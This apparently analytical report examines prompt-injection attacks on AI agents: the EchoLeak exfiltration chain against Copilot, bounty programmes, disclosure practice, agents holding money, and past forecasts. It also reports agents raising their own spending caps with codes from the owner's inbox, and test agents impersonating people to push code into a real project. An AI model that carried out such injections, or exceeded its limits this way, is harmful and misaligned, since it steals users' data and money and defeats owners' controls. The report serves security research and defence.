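In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, worked out how to steal an organisation's data by sending one of its employees an email. Copilot could read the employee's messages and files but couldn't send email itself, so the attack needed another way to get the data out:

1. The attacker sends an email worded like an ordinary request to a colleague. Microsoft's filter for prompt injections lets it through.
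2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with internal material.
3. The model follows the email's instructions and puts sensitive details into a web address, which it includes in its answer as the location of an image. Copilot normally removes outside links, but its filter misses this way of writing them.
4. The employee's program tries to load the image automatically. Requesting the address also transmits the details inside it.
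5. The program accepts images only from approved sites, so the attacker routes the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. That service contacts the attacker's server and delivers the data.

The employee does not have to open the email or click a link, but does have to use Copilot. The email also contains an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee sees at most a broken image.

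Aim reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which had begun repairs by April and finished them in May with a change to its own servers. The details became public on 11 June under CVE-2025-32711, the flaw's number in an international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

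Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* reports Microsoft's confirmation that the flaw affected no customers, although Copilot's default settings had very likely put most organisations that used it at risk. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* also reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Neither account explains how Microsoft checked. Microsoft runs the servers, so it could search records that outsiders can't see, but Copilot's audit log could at that time omit files the assistant had read. Microsoft also had an obvious interest in giving a reassuring answer.

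Even if Microsoft is right, the repair prevented harm only if somebody else would have used the flaw. Copilot stayed vulnerable for about four months after Aim discovered the flaw, and there is no report of a criminal using it in that time. The repair can't explain the lack of reported criminal use during those months, because Microsoft hadn't finished it. Criminals may not have known about the flaw, or may not have been looking for one.

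Attackers start exploiting serious software flaws an average of three days after publication, but Aim published nothing until the four-month repair was complete. OpenAI also had time before publication to repair ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. Hidden text in an email could make the feature search a connected Gmail account and send out what it found. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August.

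### One repair for every customer

Copilot runs on Microsoft's computers, so when Microsoft changes a filter there, the change applies to every customer's next request. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* labels the EchoLeak flaw "exclusively-hosted-service", which means customers have no copy to update. By the time someone who read about EchoLeak in June could try it, Copilot no longer had the flaw.

Software that customers run themselves gives attackers much longer to exploit a flaw. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 organisations each have their own copy of a program, and every week 5% of those still using the vulnerable version install the repair. After six months, about 2,600 (10,000 × 0.95²⁶) would still be vulnerable to attackers who learned of the flaw from the repair announcement. In practice, attackers began using newly published flaws in the medical records system OpenEMR within 24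 hours.

With ordinary software, criminals have relied most on the period between a flaw's publication and the last customer's update. Central repair removes that period, but it doesn't protect anyone before the vendor learns of the flaw. A vendor's mistake can also reach every customer as quickly as a repair.

### Payloads that stop working

AI companies replace their models every few months, so a payload may also stop working because of a change that had nothing to do with it. Attack success rates fell sharply between Anthropic's older and newer models, which suggests how large this effect can be, but not how long one criminal's payload would last on a product that keeps changing.

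Layered defences make this problem worse for the attacker. EchoLeak had to get past an injection filter, a link filter and a restriction on images, and it depended on a particular Teams service. Suppose each of these four steps has a 90% chance of surviving each month's updates, independently of the others. The chance that all four still work is 0.9⁴, or 66%, after one month and about 8% after six. An attack that needs only one step would have a 53% chance of still working after six months.

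A criminal would have to keep testing and rewriting such an attack, which raises C, the cost term in the profit calculation. A ready-made tool would also be hard to sell if it stopped working a month after purchase. However, AI models can now do much of the rewriting, and the attacker may need to replace only the part that broke.

Model changes can also help attackers. A failed payload stays in the target's mailbox unless someone deletes it, and a later assistant with more tools or different training might follow its instructions.

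### What companies pay for

A bug bounty is a payment to someone who finds a flaw and reports it privately. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft pay for some prompt injections, while Anthropic's rules are less explicit about them. The amounts below are the highest published for the most relevant category and exclude bonuses.

| Company | What qualifies | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Google | An attack that changes a victim's account or data, leaks sensitive data or causes similar harm | $20,000 for changes to an account or data, $15,000 for leaks |
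| OpenAI | An injection that hijacks another person's agent and works at least half the time | $7,500 |
| Anthropic | Flaws in code and infrastructure, but not the content of a model's responses | No maximum in the policy, but $100 if the report only leads to new documentation |
| Microsoft, consumer Copilot | An attack that affects someone other than the attacker | $12,000 for information disclosure, $30,000 for the worst code injection |

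Google's AI bug bounty programme appears to exclude prompt injections that only change what a model says and to pay for those that cause a security breach. This would explain why SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are out of scope, while OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists an indirect injection that unlocks someone's front door among the qualifying examples. Microsoft makes a similar distinction in its *Copilot Bounty Program*.

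In March, OpenAI (2026) included third-party prompt injection in a new safety bug bounty programme. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a limit of $7,500. OpenAI pays far more for conventional flaws. A critical flaw in a core product can earn $30,000, and an exceptional one $100,000 before bonuses, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). OpenAI can move reports between the two programmes, so an injection that meets the security criteria might earn more than $7,500.

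OpenAI's requirement that an attack work half the time excludes some attacks that criminals would want. A payload that works 5% of the time would hijack about 500 agents if it reached 10,000, but whoever discovered it would not qualify for this reward.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product EchoLeak affected, has had a narrower bounty programme than consumer Copilot. In 2026 Microsoft opened the programme for one month, only to participants in a hacking event, and offered up to $8,000 for information disclosure. At a 2025 event, it had doubled the reward for injections that stole data without any action by the user. Other reports may still earn a reward under a newer policy, described in ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, that covers important findings outside the usual programmes.

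Published bounty totals show that many people are looking for flaws, but not how many find prompt injections. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026) reports that Microsoft paid 562 researchers for 2,531 reports in the year to June 2026, an average of about $7,900 per report across all its products. Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products by October 2025. Its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes one AI hacking event in Tokyo that produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. If Google's $430,000 total includes that event, nearly all the money came from a few days' work by invited researchers.

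### Would a thief take the bounty?

On the FBI's figures, a thief who kept 42% of the money from an average payment fraud by impersonation would earn about $52,000. Someone interested only in money would prefer OpenAI's $7,500 bounty unless the theft had at least a 14% chance of succeeding, and Google's $20,000 bounty unless it had at least a 39% chance.

But a bounty pays only once, while a thief can use the same flaw on many victims until somebody notices. With ten possible victims, a 1.4% chance of success with each would, on average, match OpenAI's reward. The bounty, however, carries no risk of arrest and requires no money mule. Few people probably make this calculation, and bounties are likely to mainly influence honest researchers, who can afford to spend weeks on a product if they will be paid for what they find.

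A very small reward may not have even that effect. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes injections by the researcher Aonan Guan that could make three agents working on GitHub leak access keys or tokens. Anthropic rated the flaw in its agent 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100, the amount its May 2026 policy offers for reports that lead only to documentation changes. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first dismissed the finding about its Copilot agent as a known issue it could not reproduce, then paid $500. Google didn't disclose its payment.

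Bounty programmes also struggle to handle the number of reports. Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software on 1 October 2026 because of a surge in automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to Markovic's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Researchers can still use Google's other programmes. The Internet Bug Bounty had already paused submissions by May, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). A genuine report of an injection is easier to miss among hundreds of false ones.

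### Repairs that leave the weakness

Microsoft had repaired a similar flaw in the same product before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack from February 2024 in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The user had to click the link to send the data. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024, and about six months later Aim found a way to take data without a click. Microsoft has since recorded more Copilot flaws that could disclose information, including *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*.

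In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison calls the attack an extended variant of ones already seen in a dozen products. All these attacks need private data, text from an attacker and a way to send data out. A repair that blocks one way of writing a link leaves all three in place. Amazon went further and stopped its business assistant, Q, from displaying links at all, which closes the whole route but makes the assistant less useful.

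A vendor's central repairs don't reach agents that people build or host themselves. Guan's attacks worked on tools that developers add to their own projects, often at a fixed version, so a project can keep running the vulnerable version after the vendor has changed the current one. Microsoft's rules for the 2026 event also excluded insecurely designed customer-built agents. The best-funded searches therefore concentrate on products that vendors can repair quickly, and a small company with its own payment agent may have nobody testing it.

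A vendor can also fail to use what it learns. Cline left a researcher's reports unanswered for weeks, and Bankr lost a working safeguard when it rewrote its agent.

### Arguments about publishing details

The reason to keep a flaw private until it is repaired is that criminals cannot copy an attack they haven't heard of. But private reporting is not perfectly secret. Whoever attacked Cline apparently found the researcher's test before he had published anything.

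Once a vendor has repaired a product centrally, publishing the attack no longer endangers that product, but it may teach attackers how to attack others. Aim warned that other assistants could have the same weakness. Aim sells protection against it, but the dozen earlier examples support the warning. Withholding the exact payload offers limited protection when an AI model can write a new one.

Unlike a private repair, publication puts pressure on a slow vendor, as it did when Cline removed its vulnerable workflow on the day the researcher went public. It also warns people who have to update something themselves. None of the three companies Guan contacted published an advisory or a CVE number for these flaws, so security scanners had no record to check against and users of old versions might never learn of the risk.

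Disclosure practice varies, even within one company. In 2026, Microsoft published a CVE record for a Copilot flaw although it had already fixed the flaw and customers had nothing to do. OpenAI's policy is to list its confirmed CVEs publicly. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. Waiting makes the most sense when the vendor can repair every copy, and the least when users must replace the vulnerable version themselves.

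### Brake or lack of interest

If repairs are holding criminals back, there should be signs of criminals trying. The table gives three places to look.

| Evidence | If repairs are the main obstacle | If criminals have little interest |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and logs from before a repair | Some criminals had already used the flaw | Only researchers had used it |
| Attempts to reuse published attacks | Many, mostly unsuccessful | Few |
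| Agents that remain unrepaired | Crime moves to them | Little crime there either |

Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak fits the right-hand column of the first row. For the second row, Google found little use of published attacks on the web, but criminals have no reason to try an attack they know a vendor has blocked everywhere. Email providers could produce better evidence by counting messages containing EchoLeak's unusual links before and after June 2025.

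Duplicate reports to bounty programmes can also help estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose one group of researchers finds 40 flaws in a product and another independently finds 30, with 10 in common. The second group found a quarter of the first group's flaws, so it probably found about a quarter of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 120. Together the groups found 60, which would leave another 60 for others to find. Researchers tend to search in the same places, so the real total would probably be higher. The claim that researchers leave criminals little to find would be more convincing if duplicates were very common even among researchers who used different methods.

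The third row is the most direct comparison. The attacks on Cline and Grok's wallet both exploited weaknesses that a company had left open, as we would expect if disclosure, bug bounties and repairs hold attackers back. The Next Web also mentions a procurement agent that attackers manipulated into approving $5 million in fraudulent orders, but it gives no victim or date, so this is weak evidence.

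GitHub is a better test of whether repairs hold attackers back, because many projects run their own agents there, strangers can send those agents text, and repairs reach them unevenly. Nakibly and Babo still found so few hidden attacks on other people's agents on GitHub that repairs are unlikely to explain the shortage. Quick repairs probably prevent some crimes against the largest hosted assistants, but a lack of criminal interest better explains why so few people attack agents that vendors cannot repair for everyone.

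## What changes when agents hold money and credentials

Criminals may take more interest in hijacking agents once agents hold more worth stealing. People and companies are giving agents three powers, each of which affects a different part of an attacker's profit calculation.

| Power | What the agent can do | Effect on the attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Enter accounts with passwords, access tokens or a browser that is already logged in | Raises V, because each hijacked agent leads to more valuable things |
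| Spend authority | Move money without a person approving that payment | Raises a, because more agents can pay, and k if the payment is hard to reverse |
| Autonomy | Work through many steps without a person watching | Raises s, because nobody interrupts the attack, and k, because the victim complains later |

An agent can have credentials, spend authority or autonomy without having the others. A banking assistant can have credentials to read a customer's transactions but no authority to move money. A shopping agent with a $50 prepaid balance has spend authority but little else to steal. An agent that works overnight has more autonomy than one whose user watches every step.

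The attacks on Cline and Bankr show why it matters whether an agent can spend money. Cline's issue-sorting agent had a route to valuable credentials and a lot of autonomy, but it couldn't pay anyone. Whoever took the publishing tokens would have needed to commit a second crime to make money from them. Bankr's agent could send cryptocurrency, so a thief could deceive it and collect the money in a single step. An agent's ability to spend also lowers C, because the thief doesn't need a money mule.

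An agent that can spend money can lose large sums without being attacked. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens to a stranger who had asked for about $320 in cryptocurrency. The agent's operator valued the tokens at about $450,000. Reports describe the transfer as an error, so it doesn't belong on the five-stage scale, but a payment limit would have stopped it whether it was an error or a theft.

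### How much money agents handle

Far more agents probably hold credentials than have authority to spend money. Cline's extension for code editors alone has about five million installs, and coding agents often run on computers that hold access tokens. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), a study from Cornell Tech and Yale, reports rapid adoption of personal agents such as OpenClaw, Hermes, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Users often give these agents access to their email, payment methods and browser sessions. A browser keeps its user logged in to many websites, so an agent working inside it may not need any passwords.

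Some banks are pushing back and have begun to block agents or limit them to reading.

Technology companies are building ways for agents to pay. Amazon's cloud division made its agent payment service generally available on 18 August 2026, with support for wallets from Coinbase and Stripe, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026). Circle, the company behind the cryptocurrency USDC, offers wallets that agents can use to book flights or pay for subscriptions. Davidovic and Tourpe wrote for the International Monetary Fund in April that payment networks and financial institutions were also experimenting, but that adoption was still at an early stage (*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, 2026). The availability of these services doesn't show how much money agents spend.

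The best measurements of actual spending come from x402, a protocol for small payments over the web. An agent asks a website for some data, the site replies with a price, and the agent signs a payment in USDC, which is pegged to the dollar. A separate company submits the payment to a blockchain and usually covers the transaction fee. Anyone can count the payments because the blockchain is public.

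*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026. They were worth $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each. But 21% of the payments were fictitious, meaning a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within groups of linked wallets. Some of these transfers may be ordinary company bookkeeping, but they aren't evidence of agents buying things from strangers.

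Independent spending could therefore be anywhere from $187,861, the amount that demonstrably reached a service listed in the main x402 catalogue, to $20.3 million. Over 280 days, that is about $670 to $72,000 a day.

Announced capacity can also far exceed use. The catalogue advertised 25,163 services on Base, but these led to only 811 distinct recipients, of which 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10.

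CryptoSlate reported in April that $28 trillion had flowed through crypto's "agent economy", and that 76% of it was bots moving stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that track an ordinary currency. The $28 trillion is more than 600,000 times the x402 total, so it evidently measures something else. A trading bot that follows fixed rules doesn't read web pages or emails, so prompt injection can't change what it does. Its transactions don't show how many people have an agent that can buy things for them.

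The x402 figures help explain why thieves have had little to gain from agents that pay. If criminals had diverted 1% of the possibly independent spending over those nine months, they would have taken about $203,000, close to the highest estimate for the single theft from Grok's wallet. However, payments are an imperfect guide to what thieves could take, because a thief who controls an agent may be able to empty its wallet, including money the agent would never have spent.

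### Agents that raised their own limits

A spending cap can protect that balance only if the agent can't change the cap. Breckenridge and colleagues tested this with Circle's agent wallets, which let the owner cap what the agent spends per payment, day, week or month. Changing the cap requires a one-time code, which Circle emails to the owner. The researchers gave the agent access to the owner's inbox, as many users of personal agents would.

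The wallet held 10 USDC and had a daily cap of 0.01 USDC, or one cent. The researchers asked the agent to pay three invoices of one cent each, so paying them all that day would break the cap. They didn't mention the cap in the task, and nobody tried to deceive the agent. They ran this test 20 times with each of ten models.

Nine of the ten models raised the cap in at least one run, using the code from the inbox. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which paid up to the limit every time and told the user about the remaining invoices. How often models raised the cap varied widely and did not consistently rise or fall with capability.

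This result counts models rather than attempts. A model that raised the cap once in 20 runs counts the same as one that did it every time, so "nine out of ten" could mean anything from 4.5% to 90% of the 200 attempts. The result also doesn't measure prompt injection, because there was no attacker. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) gives the nine-in-ten figure under a headline about trickery, which makes it easy to mistake for a prompt injection result.

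Breckenridge and colleagues ran two further tests with an attacker, again with 20 runs for each model:

- **Encouragement:** The agent had the same invoices to pay, but the inbox also contained an email encouraging it to raise the cap. The number of models that did so in at least one run fell from nine to seven. Two models raised the cap less often than before because they recognised the email as a likely injection and left the decision to the user.
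- **Impersonation:** The agent only had to summarise the inbox, and the attacker posed as the user and asked for two cents. Five models raised the cap and paid at least once. The Qwen and DeepSeek models did so frequently and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so once, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and the GPT and Claude models were largely resistant.

The impersonation test is the most relevant to theft. The attacker needed only the user's email address and couldn't see how the agent responded. The researchers had refined the emails to work on as many models as possible, so a criminal who knew which model a victim used might succeed more often. They reported the problem to Circle in September 2026, and Circle now warns users never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email account. This puts the flaw at stage two, with no known thefts.

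A cap that the agent can raise does not limit V in the profit calculation. In this test, the limit was the balance, which was a thousand times the daily cap.

Access to email also puts other accounts at risk, because many services reset passwords by email. In another test, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro reset the user's Amazon password for someone impersonating the user. The agent did not have the Amazon password beforehand, so a list of the passwords an agent holds can greatly understate how many accounts it can reach.

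### Controls the model cannot override

Several defences work even when a payload has manipulated the model. CryptoSlate recommends letting the model propose a payment while separate code checks the recipient, amount and timing. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) similarly argues for hard limits as close to the wallet as possible, including an expiry date for the agent's authority and a way to revoke it in an emergency. Amazon's service checks each proposed payment against a budget before signing it, and developers can set payment sessions to expire.

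*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) includes a small test of how models and outside controls work together. An agent attempted ten cryptocurrency tasks with each of two Claude models, and six of the tasks contained an injection. Claude Opus 5.5 resisted five of the six. In the sixth, a page of documentation contained instructions to deposit money with a fake service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. Opus proposed the payment, as did Claude Haiku, a smaller model. A list of approved recipients blocked the deposit both times.

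According to Haiku's output, it also tried to follow two more of the injections, but a safety filter blocked the attempts. The researchers asked other AI models to judge a payment equivalent to the fake deposit, and those models approved it. A second model can evidently make the same mistake as the first, but a fixed list doesn't depend on how convincing the page is. The agents had information showing that they were in a research environment, which may have made them more cautious than they would be with real money.

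A list of approved recipients suits some jobs better than others. A company that pays the same 20 suppliers every month can list them and block payments to everyone else. A shopping agent is useful partly because it can buy from sellers its user has never heard of, so a strict list would make it less useful. Its user has to rely more on spending limits, and a dishonest seller can keep its charges below those.

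Dishonest sellers may not need prompt injection either. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers. Nine models fell for a seller's trap at least once. In 79% of the cases where a model fell for a trap, the seller had charged twice or quoted more than the list price. A person might have made the same mistakes, and a seller who can profit from them has less reason to write an injection.

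Asking the user to confirm a payment is the most obvious defence against larger thefts, but the request has to reach the user. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no approval system can be secure if every message between the user and the payment service passes through a computer the agent controls. The agent can then read whatever the user receives and imitate the user's reply. The service needs proof that the approval came from a separate device that the agent can't operate.

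A physical security key with a button but no screen isn't enough, because the user can't see which payment they are approving. The researchers built a phone app that shows the payment and asks for a button press or a fingerprint. The app can't help a user who approves every payment without reading it.

Government guidance also favours keeping people involved. In May, CISA (2026) and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on agents. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Cybersecurity Dive quotes a recommendation for human approval "where the cost of error is high", for example before resetting systems or deleting important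 records.

An organisation that followed this advice would have few agents holding anything worth stealing. But it is only advice, and it conflicts with the main reason for buying an agent, which is to have it do valuable work unattended. Under a more selective rule from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency for government bodies, people should be able to intervene when an action is irreversible or high-risk. This would let an agent make small card payments but stop it from emptying a cryptocurrency wallet. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that American agencies added ten voluntary practices in October for responding after an agent has gone wrong.

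Banks and card companies can also recover money after a payment, which lowers k, but this may be harder when an agent made the payment. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) gives the example of an agent that buys a shirt when the user only asked it to find one. The payment records show the charge but not the task, so a bank can't use them to determine whether the agent exceeded its instructions. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, would generally require such agents to keep real-time records of their actions. Without these records, a bank might treat a hijacked agent's purchase as authorised by the customer and leave the money with the thief.

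An April 2026 article in Fortune describes a proposed standard for locking funds and reimbursing users when an agent fails. Reimbursement alone doesn't deter thieves, because it moves the loss from the user to someone else and leaves the thief's income unchanged. Temporarily locking the funds could reduce k by giving the victim a chance to object before the thief can spend them.

### When more money outweighs better defences

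Agents are gaining control of money while models become harder to fool. Whether theft becomes more profitable depends on which changes faster. To compare the two, we can hold every term in the profit calculation fixed except V, s and the share of payments that are reversed.

Suppose an attacker spends $1.50 for each agent reached that can pay. That is the figure in the earlier example of the fake library page if the scammer rents a $150 tool and 100 of the month's 1,000 visiting agents can pay. The attacker breaks even when s × V × k equals $1.50, so the success rate needed, s, is $1.50 ÷ (V × k).

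| Amount the agent can spend | No payments reversed | 58% reversed | 95% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 15% | 36% | Impossible |
| $100 | 1.5% | 3.6% | 30% |
| $1,000 | 0.15% | 0.36% | 3% |
| $10,000 | 0.015% | 0.036% | 0.3% |

The middle column uses the share of money that banks froze when the FBI asked them to. The 95% figure is an assumption about a payment system in which most victims complain in time. In the top right cell, even an attack that always worked would earn only 50 cents per agent.

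In Anthropic's browser tests, one attack in 148 (0.68%) worked against Claude Mythos Preview. At that rate, an attacker would lose money on agents that can spend $100. On agents that can spend $1,000, the attacker would take about $6.80 for every $1.50 spent if payments were irreversible, but would lose money if victims got 95% of the payments reversed. On agents that can spend $10,000, the attack would be profitable in all three columns.

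A tenfold increase in the amount an agent can spend cancels out a tenfold fall in the success rate of attacks. In the same browser tests, the success rate was 80.41% for the older Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards, about 119 times higher than for Mythos Preview. If users had let the older model spend $50, they could let the newer one spend about $5,950 before the attacker's expected income was as high as before. If they also moved from payments with 95% reversed to payments that nobody can reverse, the attacker would keep 20 times as much of each theft, and expected income would reach its earlier level at a spending limit of only about $300.

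These figures are more useful for comparing situations than for predicting crime. The success rate depends partly on the amount, since a model may be less likely to make a $10,000 payment than a $10 one, and owners tend to protect larger sums more carefully. A criminal outside a laboratory would probably succeed less often than Anthropic's test attacks did. But if AI cut the attacker's costs a hundredfold, every percentage in the table would fall by the same factor, and a $10 limit would no longer offer much protection.

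The table suggests that large thefts should come first where payments are irreversible. For any given amount, an attacker who steals irreversible payments can break even at one-twentieth of the success rate needed by one who loses 95% of the takings to reversals. The licence scam's card payments also went through Stripe, which could close the seller's account after enough complaints. A cryptocurrency thief needs no such account and, as *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) points out, can use mixing services to make the money harder to trace.

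Cryptocurrency agents also make it easier to choose a victim, because a wallet's balance is public. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) drew on payment records and a public registry of agents to measure how people use agents. Thieves could search the same sources for wallets worth targeting, though the sources may not show which model an agent uses or whether its owner must approve payments.

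## Forecasts of mass exploitation and how they fared

People have predicted serious crime through prompt injection since soon after the attack was named. To score a forecast, we need to know what the forecaster expected, on what scale and by when. A forecast with no deadline can always come true later, so it counts as neither right nor wrong. By 5 December 2026, the losses known to have come from prompt injection totalled a few hundred thousand dollars at most.

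### Simon Willison's warnings

Willison's earliest dated forecast has held up best. In April 2023 he wrote that optimising web pages for AI search was "very quickly going to become a thing", in a passage that also appears in Marginal Revolution's *The game theory of prompt injections* (2023). He imagined product pages with hidden text telling AI systems to favour the product over its rivals. Mark Riedl had already added white text to an academic profile page, and Bing then described Riedl as a time travel expert. Google's 2026 search found businesses using the same trick. Willison gave no number or firm date, but he predicted the right use, advertising rather than theft.

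In *Why AI systems might never be secure*, Willison (2025) quoted an interview he had given to The Economist that September, in which he said "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this". The magazine added that he thought something expensive was only a matter of time, and that people might not take the risk seriously until it happened. His remark about thefts was accurate, and no confirmed case has contradicted it since. His forecast has no deadline, so it can't be scored.

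In January, Willison (2026) predicted in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* that coding agent security would have a "Challenger disaster" within a year. He was comparing programmers who give agents almost unlimited access with the people behind the 1986 space shuttle disaster, who had grown used to a danger because nothing had gone wrong yet. In the worst version, the injection would be a worm, a self-copying program that infects a programmer's machine and adds itself to the software packages the programmer publishes.

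The break-in at Cline came about six weeks later and had some of the same elements, including a coding agent with too much access and a stolen right to publish software. But it did little damage, and Willison did not treat it as the disaster he had forecast. In May he referred to a disaster "that we still haven't seen", and in August he wrote that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of this year". With about a month left in the year, the forecast has not come true.

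Willison admits that he predicts a headline-grabbing attack every six months and that "every six months it doesn't happen". His record is poor if he meant that an attack was likely each time, but unremarkable if he meant that it was a serious possibility. Suppose he made six such forecasts before January 2026, with independent outcomes. The chance of all six failing would be 1.6% if each had a 50% chance of coming true (0.5⁶), and 53% if each had a 10% chance (0.9⁶). Lenny's Newsletter, which interviewed him, summarised his view as a disaster being likely, without giving a date.

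### Worms that spread through AI

Two other forecasts were about worms. In March 2024 researchers demonstrated Morris II, a payload that made an AI email assistant leak data and pass the payload on in its replies. According to The Decoder's *Researchers develop generative AI worm that can steal data and send spam*, the researchers thought such worms could appear in the wild within two to three years, or by March 2027. *Researchers Create Self-Replicating Worm for GenAI Systems* adds that they expected "significant and undesired outcomes".

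Lemmer-Webber (2026) made a more specific forecast in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, written just after the Cline attack. The worm would start in an open-source project that used AI to review or write code, and would spread using credentials it found on infected machines. It would behave unpredictably and probably switch techniques from one attack to the next, which would make it harder to detect.

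A worm called SANDWORM_MODE had come close two weeks earlier. According to Kodem's *SANDWORM_MODE* (2026), it hid in at least 19 packages with names similar to those of real ones, and spread using stolen npm and GitHub credentials. SC Media reports that it also connected AI coding assistants to a malicious tool, with a prompt injection meant to make them send out credentials. The injection was an additional way to steal, and the worm could spread without it. The Miasma worm in June didn't need a model to follow instructions either.

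Researchers have continued to show that a prompt injection worm is possible. In July 2026 Håkon Måløy published an attack on Copilot for Word, which Willison describes. Hidden instructions in one document make Copilot copy them into the next document it helps write, and that document can infect others. Microsoft had 144 days before publication to work on a fix, but had none for the whole class of attack.

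That same month, AI agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing attacked real organisations without permission. The institute had given them internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project that it seems to have mistaken for part of its test. It emailed the maintainers under invented names, endorsed its own code from a second account and hid instructions for coding agents in a bug report. The attack failed and was an accident rather than a crime, but the agent switched methods much as Lemmer-Webber expected a worm to.

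No known criminal worm matches either forecast. The Morris II researchers' forecast has about three months left. Lemmer-Webber's "months away, if that" gave no exact date, but nine months have passed, so the timing was probably wrong.

### Forecasts from organisations

Organisations have tended to make broader predictions, including Forrester's *Predictions 2026*, several forecasts by the research company Gartner (2026), and a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

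| Forecast | Event and scale | Deadline | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester, 2025 | An AI agent deployment causes a public breach and dismissals | End of 2026 | Breach arguably happened, dismissals unconfirmed |
| David C, December 2025 | A wave of breaches like those from SQL injection may follow if developers ignore the risk | None | Impossible to score |
| Gartner, March 2026 | Half of companies' incident response work concerns custom-built AI applications | 2028 | Not due |
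| Gartner, April 2026 | 25% of companies' generative AI applications have at least five minor security incidents a year, up from 9% in 2025 | 2028 | Not due |
| Gartner, April 2026 | 15% have at least one major incident a year, up from 3% in 2025 | 2029 | Not due |
| Google, April 2026 | Attempted indirect injections grow in scale and sophistication | "Near future" | Some more sophisticated attempts, growth in scale unmeasured |
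| Gartner, June 2026 | 25% of breaches come through AI agents | 2028 | Not due |
| Proofpoint, July 2026 | New techniques appear, such as injections in calendar invitations and malicious advertisements | "Upcoming months" | Related email attacks reported, no documented campaign using either named technique |

The case that best fits Forrester's forecast is the takeover of high-profile Instagram accounts, which Willison noted in June. Hackers asked Meta's AI support bot to link the accounts to a new email address. This was not a prompt injection, because the bot did what Meta had built it to do, but for people who did not own the accounts. Forrester's analyst also worried about ordinary mistakes, warning that agents without proper guardrails might sacrifice accuracy for speed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester*.

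Gartner's forecasts have the same limitation, because a security incident involving an AI application need not involve an injection. Gartner has also changed the explanation behind one of them. In December 2024, Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back to* (2024) reported Gartner's prediction that "AI agent abuse" by outsiders and malicious insiders would account for 25% of breaches by 2028. In June 2026, Gartner kept the percentage and the year but attributed the breaches to poorly managed machine identities and a lack of suitable policy controls, so a breach in 2028 could count under one version of the forecast but not the other.

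Google predicted more attempts, and even a large increase in attempts would not mean that thefts had increased. The fake-licence campaign that Mascellino covered in July was more sophisticated than most of what Google had found. But later searches looked at different material, such as HTTP headers and GitHub comments, so they can't measure growth in attempts since Google's search.

### The right reasons, if not the right dates

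Sander Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks on language models. Before the attacks on Cline and Bankr, Schulhoff argued in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that serious harm had not occurred because companies had not deployed agents widely and the agents were not yet very good. Schulhoff predicted that people would lose money and data as capable agents spread, but set no deadline. The later attacks fit this explanation, since the attackers chose one agent with a route to publishing software and another that could send cryptocurrency.

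Schulhoff's explanation fits coding agents less well. Millions of programmers now use them, yet Nakibly and Babo found few attacks on them on GitHub. Schulhoff also doubted that more capable models would be harder to fool, but Anthropic's newer models have done much better in the company's own tests.

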